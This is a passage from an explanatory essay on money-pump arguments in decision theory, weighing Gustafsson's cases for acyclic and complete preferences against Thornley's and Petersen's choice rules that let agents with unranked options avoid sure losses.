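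The design works for a cycle of any length. The exploiter first offers to take a small payment, and then offers the other options in the cycle one by one. It can also produce a large loss. Suppose that, whatever the drinker has already paid, they would pay one more cent for the cup they prefer in each pair. The exploiter's final offer is three lumps for a cent. The offer before it is two lumps for two cents, the one before that is one lump for three cents, and so on, back to a first offer of one lump for $1,000,000.02. At each stage the drinker prefers the present offer to the next one, so they accept the first. This takes about a hundred million potential offers, and nobody expects to meet such an exploiter, but it is a counterexample to the complaint that money pumps can only cost an agent small change.

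### How much trust in oneself the argument needs

The persistent exploiter's scheme has a weakness that the upfront version avoids. It relies on the assumption, standard in backward induction, that agents expect to choose rationally at every later point, even points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. The economist Ken Binmore objected that an agent who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that they will choose rationally next time.

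Suppose the drinker facing the persistent exploiter thinks that accepting the first swap would be irrational, and that after acting irrationally once they would probably do so again and end up with C. Refusing would lead to B, which they prefer to C, so they refuse and keep their penny. Their expectations are consistent, because accepting would have been irrational given what they expected to follow.

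In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. For trees of this kind, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need a much weaker assumption: at points the drinker can reach without choosing irrationally, they choose rationally and trust themselves to do so at other such points. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then the drinker can reach the second offer without any irrational choice, and is still rational there.
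2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then the drinker can also reach the third offer without any irrational choice, and at the second offer they expect to take C at the third. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer was irrational after all.
3. So a drinker who reached the second offer would take B. At the first offer they expect this, and they prefer A− to B. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

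Paying is clearly rational for a drinker who expects to end up with B otherwise, and the drinker can expect that without inconsistency. So it is not true that the drinker would be irrational whether or not they paid.

Other designs try to do without backward induction. In Tom Dougherty's version, the agent owns one unit each of A, B and C, and each of the three swaps is an improvement whatever happens with the other two. A drinker who has one cup of each kind and makes all three swaps ends up with the same three cups and a penny less. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that the goods have to come in interchangeable units, and that the drinker's taste for another cup must not depend on the cups they already have. The swaps also must not affect how the drinker chooses later. These requirements make Dougherty's version less general than the upfront version.

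### Choosers who do not look ahead

The Upfront Money Pump works only against drinkers with foresight. A myopic drinker sees no reason to pay for the cup they are already holding, refuses to swap one lump for two, and leaves with three. A naive drinker also escapes, because they never set out to get A−. An exploiter who had only the standard and upfront pumps would need to know how a victim chooses before deciding which one to use.

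Gustafsson's *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated* addresses this difficulty with one pump that works on all three kinds of agent. Minimally sophisticated agents look ahead but rely only on the weak form of self-trust. The article appeared in the April 2025 issue of *Mind*. It illustrates a cyclic ranking with an impossible staircase on which A appears higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the picture.

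A universal pump makes the argument neater and answers the objection that cyclic preferences are safe as long as nobody can tell how the agent chooses. It probably doesn't change much for someone who already accepted the two separate pumps, because the argument only requires that, for each kind of agent, there is some possible decision tree in which it loses. The paper's title does not include resolute agents among those the pump exploits.

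The pay-first design also works against some agents whose preferences are not cyclic. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use it against people who dislike betting on unknown odds, even if their preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone will draw a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather have a $100 ticket on red from the first urn than one on red from the second, and likewise for black.

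Suppose the agent is about to learn whether the two balls match. If they match, the two tickets of each colour win in exactly the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers the first urn for either colour. If they don't match, each of the first urn's tickets wins exactly when the second urn's ticket of the other colour does. That leaves only two distinct bets, and however the agent ranks them, it will rate the second urn's ticket at least as highly as the first's for at least one colour.

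For that colour, the agent prefers the first urn's ticket now, but knows that this preference will disappear whatever they learn. Suppose they are given that ticket with a small penalty attached, and told that after the news they may swap it for the second urn's ticket. They foresee that they would swap, because the penalty would make them prefer the second ticket. They don't want that ticket now, so they will accept a further small penalty to avoid both the news and the offer. They could have kept the first ticket without the further penalty by refusing every offer. Myopic and naive agents avoid this loss, and Elga and Gustafsson construct a separate pump for them.

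### From a loss to a verdict on the preferences

Suppose that the foresighted drinker does pay the penny. It takes further premises to conclude that their preferences are irrational, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explicitly leave that question open. Gustafsson supplies the premises in the book-length treatment. Besides the weak form of backward induction, there are four main ones:

- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational for an agent who knows the tree to follow a plan that yields X− if walking away from every offer was also an available plan and would have yielded X. This is the premise that makes the loss a sign of irrationality. It covers only sure losses, not every dominated plan.
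- **Continuity of preference in one dimension.** If X ≻ Y, there is a souring X− such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. This is the exact form of the assumption that let the dean charge for each exchange, and here it supplies the penny. If the drinker cares only about things that come in indivisible units, a small chance of losing a unit can do the same job. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.
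- **Decision-tree separability.** Because of this principle, the drinker at the third offer must compare C with A and ignore how they got there. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the natural protest that an agent who recognizes a money pump can simply refuse the trade, and this premise is the one such an agent would have to reject.
- **Preferential invulnerability.** If some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in every situation. This extends the verdict to a drinker who never meets an exploiter.

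The argument also assumes that the tree is possible, which matters when the options are unusual.

Some philosophers object to the word "available" in the first premise. At the first offer, the drinker can't make their later self refuse two lumps, so these philosophers say that the plan leading to A wasn't really open to the drinker and that paying the penny was no mistake. Gustafsson agrees that paying may be rational given the preferences, but replies that the argument is against the preferences themselves, since they stop the drinker from carrying out the better plan.

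Brian Hedden compares such cases to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players reach an outcome that both like less than one they could have reached together. The comparison seems weak here because the players in a prisoner's dilemma want different things, while the drinker at the first offer and the drinker at the third have the same preferences. The later drinker also knows exactly what the earlier one did, so it is strange that they can't cooperate.

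### If exploiters are rare

Hardly anyone will ever face the Upfront Money Pump, and Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may reasonably think such a scheme unlikely. Cyclic preferences might even do the agent more good than harm. Others have suggested that competition between exploiters would drive down the price of each swap.

Gustafsson answers these objections by appealing to preferential invulnerability. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, and the argument is not that cyclic preferences are likely to cost someone money. Competition among exploiters would reduce each one's profit, but the victim would still lose money.

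This is a good reply if the issue is what rationality requires, but it gives up any claim about what will happen to agents with cyclic preferences. Whether people, firms or artificial agents will come under pressure to abandon such preferences depends heavily on how rare exploiters are and what incoherent choosers lose in practice.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Some apparent cycles disappear once we describe the options properly. In John Broome's example, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome differs from staying at home instead of mountaineering. If we treat these as two options, the person has a sensible ranking of four options, with no cycle.

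The drinker might respond in the same way. They prefer A− to B, but they may prefer B to paying a penny for one lump when they could have kept that lump for free. If so, they should refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, which leaves them with two lumps and no loss.

Gustafsson objects that if agents may divide up outcomes however they like, no sequence of choices can violate acyclicity, because some finer description will always remove the violation. We therefore need a rule about which differences count. The proposed rule treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A person may rationally care about cowardice, so it can distinguish two ways of staying at home. According to Gustafsson, a person may not rationally care about the mere fact that they could have had the cup for free, so that fact can't make two outcomes different.

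The same rule deals with a related worry. Suppose that Broome's traveller also prefers mountaineering to staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. The traveller's preferences now form a real cycle, but the exploiter seems unable to run the pump, since nobody can choose between mountaineering and an option whose only alternative is Rome. But if that option is described as staying at home without being a coward, it can be offered as an alternative to mountaineering, and the pump is possible again.

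Some restriction of this kind is clearly necessary, but it makes an argument about the structure of preferences depend on a view about what it is rational to care about. Many people hate being cheated, apart from the money they lose, and it isn't obvious that this is irrational. But this preference protects only a drinker who has it, so one who cares only about taste, sugar and money will still pay.

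### Agents that regulate themselves

Arif Ahmed's defence of cyclic preferences doesn't require any new description of the cups. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any choice that could lead through permitted steps to a result it would reject if it chose directly among the results of all the plans. The drinker would reject A− in such a choice because A would also be an option, so they refuse the first offer and keep their penny.

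Gustafsson's main reply is that the earlier argument still applies: the drinker expects to get B if they refuse, and prefers A− to B, so refusing is irrational by their own preferences. Ahmed answers that drinkers who refuse avoid exploitation, whether or not they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether rationality requires acyclic preferences. That may be so, but it is relevant to whether cyclic preferences must lead to a loss. To show that they must, the defender of the money pump needs a tree in which self-regulation fails.

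John Cantwell proposed a decision problem in which the drinker first picks one of three branches, which lead to choices between A− and B, between B− and C, and between C− and A. Whichever branch they pick, they end up paying for a cup that another branch offered for free. But a drinker who came with one lump may leave with C−, which they like better than what they brought, and it isn't clear that anyone has exploited them.

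Gustafsson has a more successful design. Suppose that the drinker has a ticket for a random cup, which is equally likely to contain one, two or three lumps. The exploiter first offers to go away for a penny. If the drinker refuses, they find out which cup they have, and the exploiter offers a swap for two pennies:

- from one lump to three,
- from two lumps to one,
- from three lumps to two.

If the drinker's preferences stay cyclic when the cups differ in price by a couple of pennies, they would accept whichever swap comes up. They therefore get a random cup either way, but pay two pennies if they refuse at the start and one if they accept. So they accept, although they could have had a random cup for nothing. Self-regulation doesn't help, because these are the only two results they can expect to reach, and in a direct choice they would have rejected both in favour of the free ticket.

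A defender of cyclic preferences could still question whether the drinker must prefer paying one penny to paying two. Both gambles give the same chances of one, two and three lumps, so the drinker has a reason to prefer the cheaper one. But they might instead compare the gambles case by case. If their ticket is for one lump, refusing the first offer gets them three lumps for two pennies, which they prefer to one lump for a penny, and the other two cases work the same way. Such a drinker would refuse to pay at the start, then pay two pennies to swap a free random cup for an equally random one, and think they had done well in every case. Gustafsson notes that each way of comparing gambles rests on a plausible dominance principle, and that nobody with these cyclic preferences can satisfy both.

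## The case that unranked options lead to a sure loss

The coffee drinker was exploitable because they would pay a little to exchange whichever cup they held for another. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has no preference between the two, so an exploiter can't count on her paying to exchange one for the other. Gustafsson argues that she is still exploitable, and that rationality therefore requires completeness as well as acyclicity.

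### Pumps that only might work

The obvious tree to try is the small one in which she can swap the egg (A) for the album (B), and then pay a dollar to swap back (A−). Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, writing in 1997. Neither swap goes against the woman's preferences:

A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A.

The pump is a poor way to make money because it is non-forcing. If she keeps the album, the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg, which they may not have wanted to do. She may also refuse the first swap. Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that rationality must at least permit that swap, but Gustafsson replies that Peterson's argument only works for an agent who considers each trade in isolation. An agent who looks ahead can see that giving up the egg could lead to losing a dollar, and may prefer not to trade.

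A tree that Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond closes off that escape. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the woman must first pick one of two branches, and each leads to a further choice:

| Branch | Free option | Option that costs a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The egg (A) | The album (B−) |
| Right | The album (B) | The egg (A−) |

On either branch, she might pay a dollar for something the other branch offered for free. Being cautious at the start doesn't help, because both branches carry the same risk. But she could equally take the free option, so this tree doesn't force her to pay either.

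Non-forcing pumps are still a problem for theories of how to choose when preferences have gaps. Hare has proposed one such theory, prospectism, which, roughly, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of the agent's preferences. Peterson objected in 2015, according to an abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Money pump argument'*, that prospectism permits a series of choices that the agent knows will lead to a sure loss. This could happen if one completion ranks the album above the egg, which permits the first swap, and another ranks the album below the egg less a dollar, which permits swapping back. But this looks like a reason to amend the theory rather than to fill the gap in the agent's preferences, and in 2017 Kim Kaivanto proposed a refinement that is immune to Peterson's pump.

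### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson wants a decision tree in which the agent's preferences require the loss, so that he can argue against the gap itself. In the Precaution Money Pump, the woman starts with the egg and can receive up to four offers. Trading ends as soon as she accepts one. A−− is the egg minus two dollars.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
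|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay a dollar to keep the egg | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| Second: pay two dollars to keep the egg | A−− | B | Either |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | B | A or B− | Accept |
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar | B− | A | Either |

Again, we have to read the table from the bottom. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar, so she might take either. At the third, accepting gets her the album. Refusing might lead to the album less a dollar, which is worse, or to the egg, which isn't better, so she takes the album.

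At the second offer, she therefore chooses between the egg less two dollars (A−−) and the album, and might take either because she has no preference between them. At the first offer, paying a dollar gets her A−, while refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to the album, which isn't better than A−. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

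The scheme depends on the third and fourth offers, though they seem unrelated to the loss, because they remove the free egg from the results she can expect. Without them, refusing the first offer might have let her keep the egg for free, which she prefers to paying a dollar for it, and caution would no longer be a reason to pay.

The scheme also requires the gap to survive a small worsening of either option. She must have no preference between the album and the egg less two dollars, or between the egg and the album less a dollar. By stipulation, a gap survives a small worsening of at least one of the options. Gustafsson assumes that rationality then requires symmetry, so that if someone's gap survives a small worsening of one option, it should also survive a small worsening of the other.

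A possible counterexample is a gap between existing and never existing, since it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson replies that we can restrict the theory to outcomes an agent could face in some decision problem. The egg and the album avoid this problem because each could be slightly worse.

If the woman's preferences don't change with small differences in money, an exploiter can make her loss as large as they like. The exploiter first offers to go away for a large sum. If she refuses, she faces a long series of Precaution Money Pumps with gradually smaller payments.

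Unlike the Upfront Money Pump, this tree has a point where backward induction allows the agent to continue, namely the second offer. Even so, Gustafsson shows that the weak assumption about self-trust is enough, given the two cautious steps:

1. Suppose the woman could reach all four offers without choosing irrationally. At the fourth she might take either option, so refusing the third would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of the first three refusals must therefore be irrational.
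2. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. Then the irrational refusal is the third, so she would take the album there. She might then accept or refuse the second offer, and caution makes refusing the first irrational. This is another contradiction.
3. Suppose she could reach only the second offer without choosing irrationally. Then refusing the second is irrational, so she would pay two dollars there. Refusing the first offer would cost her an extra dollar, which makes that refusal irrational after all.

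So it is irrational for her to refuse the first offer. Even if she trusts herself as little as the drinker did, she still has to pay.

### Where the precaution principle comes from

The argument depends on the two cautious steps. Gustafsson's narrower principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, applies when an agent can either take X or move on to a choice between X− and Y. If the agent prefers X to X−, does not prefer Y to X−, and knows the decision tree, the principle requires the agent to take X.

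Gustafsson calls a broader version precautionary backward induction. It counts a result as open if the agent could reach it through later choices that aren't irrational. Under this version, it is irrational to choose one option over another if some open result of the first is worse than some open result of the second, and no open result of the second is worse than any open result of the first. The argument is that such a choice has a possible downside and no possible upside.

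Gustafsson considers that argument slightly less conclusive and derives the narrower principle from four premises. The small tree with two swaps is enough to show how. Suppose the woman swaps the egg for the album, and her preferences and beliefs are not irrational.

1. If she went on to swap back, she would have paid for an egg she could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that such a sequence of choices is irrational. This is the Irrationality of Single Sourings.
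2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. This is the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. The irrational choice can't be swapping back. By then, her only options are the album and the egg less a dollar, and she prefers neither. Decision-tree separability makes the egg she gave up irrelevant.
4. So the irrational choice would be the first swap.
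5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later. This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. The first swap is therefore irrational even if she keeps the album.

The first premise goes further than the ban on sure losses in the argument against cyclic preferences, because it applies even if the agent never owned X. The pump depends on this at the third offer, where she might pay a dollar for an album she could have had for nothing. Gustafsson declined to treat a missed benefit as a sign of irrationality in the infinite series of trades. Under the first premise, a missed benefit is such a sign, but this is hard to deny when the tree has only two choices and the agent knows both of them.

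### Can a sequence be irrational if no choice in it is?

Gustafsson defends rational decomposition by arguing that an agent can't make a whole sequence of choices at once. If none of her individual choices is irrational, a requirement on the sequence gives her no guidance about when to stop.

Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in 2012, using the same two completions as before. On one, B ≻ A ≻ A−, so swapping A for B is an improvement. On the other, A ≻ A− ≻ B, so swapping B for A− is an improvement. Each swap is therefore acceptable on its own, but making both is a mistake on either completion, since both rank A above A−.

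Gustafsson answers that an agent who looks ahead wouldn't evaluate the first swap in this way. Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent is wrongly confident that she will keep the album. Gustafsson then returns to the point about guidance. That reply has some force, but it is less damaging than it looks, because at the second choice the woman could be guided by the thought that swapping back would complete a losing sequence. Gustafsson responds that swapping back would then be irrational in itself. This is compatible with rational decomposition but not with separability, so the disagreement becomes one about separability.

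The same thing happens with future-choice independence. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) held that the first swap is irrational if the agent later swaps back, and permissible if she doesn't. The later book rejects this because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that haven't happened yet. That seems right. Whether it was sensible to buy a year's gym membership depends on how much you could expect to use it, not on an unforeseeable injury in February.

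But the premise also supports an argument in the opposite direction. It seems reasonable to swap the egg for the album and keep the album. If her later choice can't affect the status of the first swap, then the first swap is reasonable even if she then swaps back. Swapping back must therefore be the irrational step, and separability is false. Gustafsson's derivation is more convincing than this one only if separability is more credible than the judgment that she may trade the egg for the album.

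One of Gustafsson's two arguments for blaming the first swap concerns regret. If the agent ends up with the egg less a dollar, she should regret giving up the egg, because she then turned down something she prefers to what she now has. When she swapped back, she turned down only the album, which she doesn't prefer to what she now has. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had suggested in 1987 that agents can escape money pumps by avoiding choices they would regret. Gustafsson replies that this gives the agent no reason to refuse the swap back, since she wouldn't regret that choice.

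The other argument is about sunk costs. One could tell her to assume, at the second choice, that her first choice was rational. She would then have to keep the album, because only keeping it would make sense of having given up the egg. Gustafsson objects that she can no longer get the egg without the charge, so it should not matter that she once could have.

This may not be the ordinary sunk-cost fallacy. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket does something they would rather not do. The woman would be using the past only to decide between two things she doesn't rank, and she would be no worse off by her own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley considers separability both crucial to the argument and probably false. The case for it is certainly weaker here than it was for the drinker, who could escape only by acting against a strict preference.

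### A later choice that she controls

The most natural objection to precaution is that the woman doesn't need it. If she refuses the third offer, nobody can make her pay a dollar for the album at the fourth, so she can keep the egg. She can even refuse all four offers without ever turning down something she prefers to the egg. It seems odd to pay a dollar now to protect herself from a choice that she will make herself and can make harmlessly.

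The objection is especially strong if she knows what she will do. Suppose she always uses a tie-breaking rule for such choices, and is certain that it will lead her to keep the album after the first swap in the two-swap tree. The first swap then seems safe, but precaution still forbids it.

Gustafsson answers that the derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes she will choose later. Its premises are as plausible for an agent who is certain as for one who isn't, so certainty can't make the swap rational. Gustafsson thinks the objection seems convincing because it is easily confused with the objection that it would be irrational for her to depart from the tie-breaking rule once she has it. This second objection would block the derivation, because it is inconsistent with separability. It belongs with what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach to plans, and he postpones it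 to the book's discussion of resolute choice.

This is a fair account of the logic, but it doesn't make the result any less strange. A calculation shows where the strangeness comes from. Suppose the woman thinks that, at the fourth offer, she would take the album less a dollar with probability p. Refusing the third offer then gives her a gamble between the egg and the album less a dollar. Let a dollar be worth 0.1 units of utility to her, and consider two completions of her preferences:

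| Completion | Egg | Album | Gamble from refusing the third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg above album | 10 | 8 | 10 − 2.1p |
| Album above egg | 8 | 10 | 8 + 1.9p |

The first completion ranks the gamble above the album as long as p is below about 0.95, while the second always ranks the album above the gamble. The completions therefore disagree unless she is nearly certain to make the bad choice. When they disagree, she has a gap between the album and the gamble, as she does between the album and the egg, so her preferences don't require her to accept the third offer. A similar calculation shows that she is free to refuse the first offer, as long as she would take the album at the third and isn't nearly certain to pay two dollars at the second.

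By contrast, someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album might value both at 10. For them, the gamble is worth 10 − 0.1p, which is less than the album for any p above zero. Any risk of losing the dollar is decisive, so precaution is good advice. Much of the principle's appeal seems to come from cases like this one. But when there is a gap, by definition, small losses aren't decisive, and a small chance of a small loss should be even less so.

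This shows that an agent can violate precaution while treating her later choices as ordinary risks and respecting all her preferences. It doesn't refute the derivation, which doesn't use probabilities, but anyone who finds such an agent reasonable has grounds to reject one of the premises. Separability is the obvious candidate. A simple policy of never taking something worse than an option already turned down would block all three pumps, but it would violate separability.

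Even if the derivation rules out rational gaps, it doesn't show that the woman would be making a mistake by refusing to pay. It assumes that her preferences are not irrational. This assumption is legitimate in an argument against gaps. If gaps were rational, she would be rationally required to pay for something she could have kept for free, so gaps can't be rational. But anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept that her preferences are irrational, and the derivation then can't be used to show that refusing would be a mistake. Only the broader principle about downsides and upsides could show that, and Gustafsson regards the argument for it as the less conclusive of the two.

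So the argument supports a claim about what rationality requires much better than it supports a prediction about how agents will behave. Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires complete preferences, an agent with incomplete preferences might refuse all four offers and keep the egg.

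### What else depends on completeness

Gustafsson's argument for completeness doesn't use any of the other axioms, but the arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. The argument for transitivity uses completeness, the argument for independence uses completeness and transitivity, and the near-pump for continuity uses all three.

The 2016 article considers someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and can't reasonably judge either to be at least as good as the other. This person may have a preferential gap, or their preferences may be complete but indeterminate, so that nothing settles which of several complete rankings is theirs. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps, but works if preferences must be complete and are merely indeterminate.

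The difference comes from what an exploiter can do with small bonuses. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between neighbouring cups and so has no cycle of strict preferences. An exploiter can create one by adding two cents to the one-lump cup and one cent to the two-lump cup. The drinker now prefers one lump to two and two to three, because of the money. If the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to them, they still prefer three lumps to one, and the exploiter can use the money pumps for cyclic preferences.

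Suppose that someone prefers playing the clarinet to teaching music, and teaching music to practising law, but doesn't rank the clarinet against law. To create a cycle, the exploiter would have to make them prefer law to the clarinet. Adding a small bonus to law won't do this, because the two options will remain unranked. A large bonus might, but it might also make them prefer law to teaching, which would remove a preference the cycle needs.

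The exploiter could instead offer a choice between the law and the clarinet, hope the agent picks the law, and then charge a penny for moving to teaching and another for moving to the clarinet. This doesn't force a loss either. An agent who looks ahead knows that the first payment will lead to the second. If they have no preference between the law and the clarinet less two pennies, they may stay with the law.

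This way out is not available if the person's preferences are only indeterminate. Each complete ranking that might be theirs is transitive, is cyclic, or can be made cyclic with small bonuses.

If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments against cyclic preferences and the coffee drinker's indifferences still stand. But the defender loses the argument against intransitive preferences that leave some options unranked, along with the money pumps for independence and continuity as Gustafsson presents them. The axioms may still hold without completeness. For example, an agent that prefers one option to another only when every utility function in a set ranks it higher can satisfy transitivity and independence while leaving many options unranked.

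In a 2019 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, Ryan Doody starts from the principle that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its alternative. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it respects this principle. If that is correct, an agent that leaves some outcomes unranked will have to give up one or the other when it chooses between uncertain prospects.

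## The case that agents with unranked options can avoid every sure loss

Gustafsson's money pumps can cost the woman with the egg and the album a dollar because she is free to take a worse version of something she has already given up. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. Thornley claims that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness and, given a few assumptions, never requires it to act against a preference. If both claims are right, an agent can keep its preferential gaps without losing anything as a result.

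### The policy at work

In the smallest tree, the woman can swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back. The policy allows the first swap. But she then keeps the album, because swapping back would leave her with the egg less a dollar, and she has already turned down the egg, which she prefers. Keeping the album is no worse by her own standards, because she has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar.

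The policy doesn't tie her to the album. Suppose the exploiter had charged her a dollar for it in the first place. She could have paid, since she doesn't rank the egg against the album less a dollar. What she can accept next depends on where the next swap would leave her:

| Offer in return for the album | Result | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The egg, if she pays another dollar | The egg, $2 down | No |
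| The egg | The egg, $1 down | No |
| The egg and her dollar back | The egg, with nothing lost | Yes |
| The egg and $3 | The egg, $2 up | Yes |

The exploiter can get her to trade back and forth between the egg and the album, but can't profit by returning her to the good she started with. As long as the sums are small, she only has to remember the best terms on which she has turned down each good.

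The other two pumps fail as well. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the agent picks a branch that offers either a free egg or the album for a dollar. In doing so she turns down the free album on the other branch, so she can't pay for the album now, and she takes the egg.

In the Precaution Money Pump, she was supposed to pay a dollar to protect herself from her own later choices. At the fourth offer, the policy stops her from paying a dollar for the album, because she has just turned it down when it was free. At the second, it stops her from paying two dollars to keep the egg, because she has already turned down the chance to keep it for one. If she refuses the first offer, she therefore ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything. Neither outcome is worse than the egg less a dollar, and the egg is better. Even under Gustafsson's broader precaution principle, she should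 now refuse.

Gustafsson would object that the policy lets past choices limit present ones, which decision-tree separability forbids. But if the policy works, the money pumps succeed only against agents who accept that principle.

### Why the policy never goes against a preference

A policy that saved the woman money by making her choose things she liked less would be a poor defence of her preferences. Thornley proves that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction. Suppose an agent can take A at once or go on to choose between B and C, where the letters now stand for any options.

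1. Suppose the agent goes on. Since it knows the tree and can predict its later choices, it wouldn't have gone on if both B and C were worse than A. So it doesn't prefer A to both of them.
2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out one option, say B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leave it with C, although it prefers B to C.
3. By transitivity, A ≻ B and B ≻ C imply A ≻ C.
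4. The agent therefore prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley notes that the proof generalizes to larger trees. This works because whenever the policy rules out an option, it also rules out everything the agent likes less, so no remaining option is worse than one already ruled out. The agent only needs to make sure that some option remains, which it can do by aiming from the start for a result that it does not consider worse than any other in the tree.

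Step 1 fails if the woman doesn't know the tree. Suppose she gives up the egg believing that she will get the album, and the exploiter then lets her choose only between getting the egg back and losing one dollar, or getting it back and losing two. The policy rules out both options, so she has to break it. But she loses money because she was misinformed, and someone with a complete ranking could lose money the same way.

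The assumption of transitivity is more restrictive. Take the person who prefers playing the clarinet to teaching music, and teaching to practising law, but doesn't rank the clarinet against law. Suppose they can take the clarinet job or go on to a choice between teaching and law. They may go on, since they don't prefer the clarinet to law. But the policy then rules out teaching, because they turned down the clarinet job, which they prefer to teaching. They have to take law, even though they prefer teaching.

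### A choice rule that doesn't need transitivity

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that works for the clarinettist and also for trees with chance events. It requires only that the agent's preferences be strongly acyclic, a weaker condition than transitivity. Economists call this condition Suzumura consistency, after Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced it in 1976. It holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all of the agent's preferences, including its indifferences. So it allows the woman's gap and the clarinettist's intransitive ranking, but not a cycle.

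The rule builds on one by Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The usual rule for agents with gaps, maximality, permits any option to which the agent prefers no other available option. Bradley argues that this is too permissive, using the example of a teacher who has only a range of marks for each student:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
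| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

When two students' ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats them as tied in that subject. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked.

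If there is one prize, maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol, but not to Bob, because Ann ranks above him. Strong maximality also excludes Carol, because she ranks equal to Bob. This rule first excludes every option to which the agent prefers another available one. It then excludes any remaining option that the agent regards as equal to an excluded one, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If preferences are transitive, the repeated step never excludes anything, so the two rules agree.

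Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option from a finite set if and only if the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste illustrates one half of the proof. They prefer three lumps to one, so the rule eliminates one lump. It then eliminates two lumps, because two are as good as one, and then three, because three are as good as two, which leaves no options. The same reasoning applies to every violation of strong acyclicity.

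For the other half, suppose the rule eliminates every option. We put two options in the same group if a chain of indifferences connects them. Each group must contain an option that the agent likes less than some other option, or the rule would have kept the whole group. We move from that option to the group containing the preferred one, and repeat. Since there are finitely many groups, we eventually return to one we have already visited. This gives a closed chain of weak preferences, at least one of them strict, which contradicts strong acyclicity.

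Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. It permits a plan at a given point in the tree if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no other plan that passes this test was previously more choiceworthy.

After the woman swaps the egg for the album, keeping the album and paying a dollar to get the egg back both satisfy the first condition. But only keeping the album was acceptable at the start, when she could still have had the egg for free, so the second condition requires her to keep it. The second condition only narrows down the plans she already finds acceptable, so it never makes her act against a preference.

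The rule also protects the clarinettist. At the start, the clarinet job excludes teaching and teaching excludes law, so they take the clarinet job and never face the choice in which following Thornley's policy would lead them to choose badly.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen defines two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it. An agent is opportunistic if its preferences and choice rule never permit it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. Opportunism implies unexploitability and is much harder to achieve, since it also rules out non-forcing pumps.

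The results depend on how the agent chooses over time. All of them assume strongly acyclic preferences and a finite tree.

| Agent and rule | Chance events? | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, strong maximality | No | None | Unexploitable, but not always opportunistic |
| Naive, dynamic rule | No | None | Opportunistic |
| Naive, dynamic rule | Yes | Stable preferences, plans valued by averaging, probabilities independent of later plans | Never accepts a plan it would have rejected earlier |
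| Sophisticated, strong maximality | No | None | Not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, dynamic rule | No | None | Opportunistic |
| Sophisticated, dynamic rule | Yes | Stable preferences, plans valued by averaging | Never accepts a plan it would have rejected earlier |

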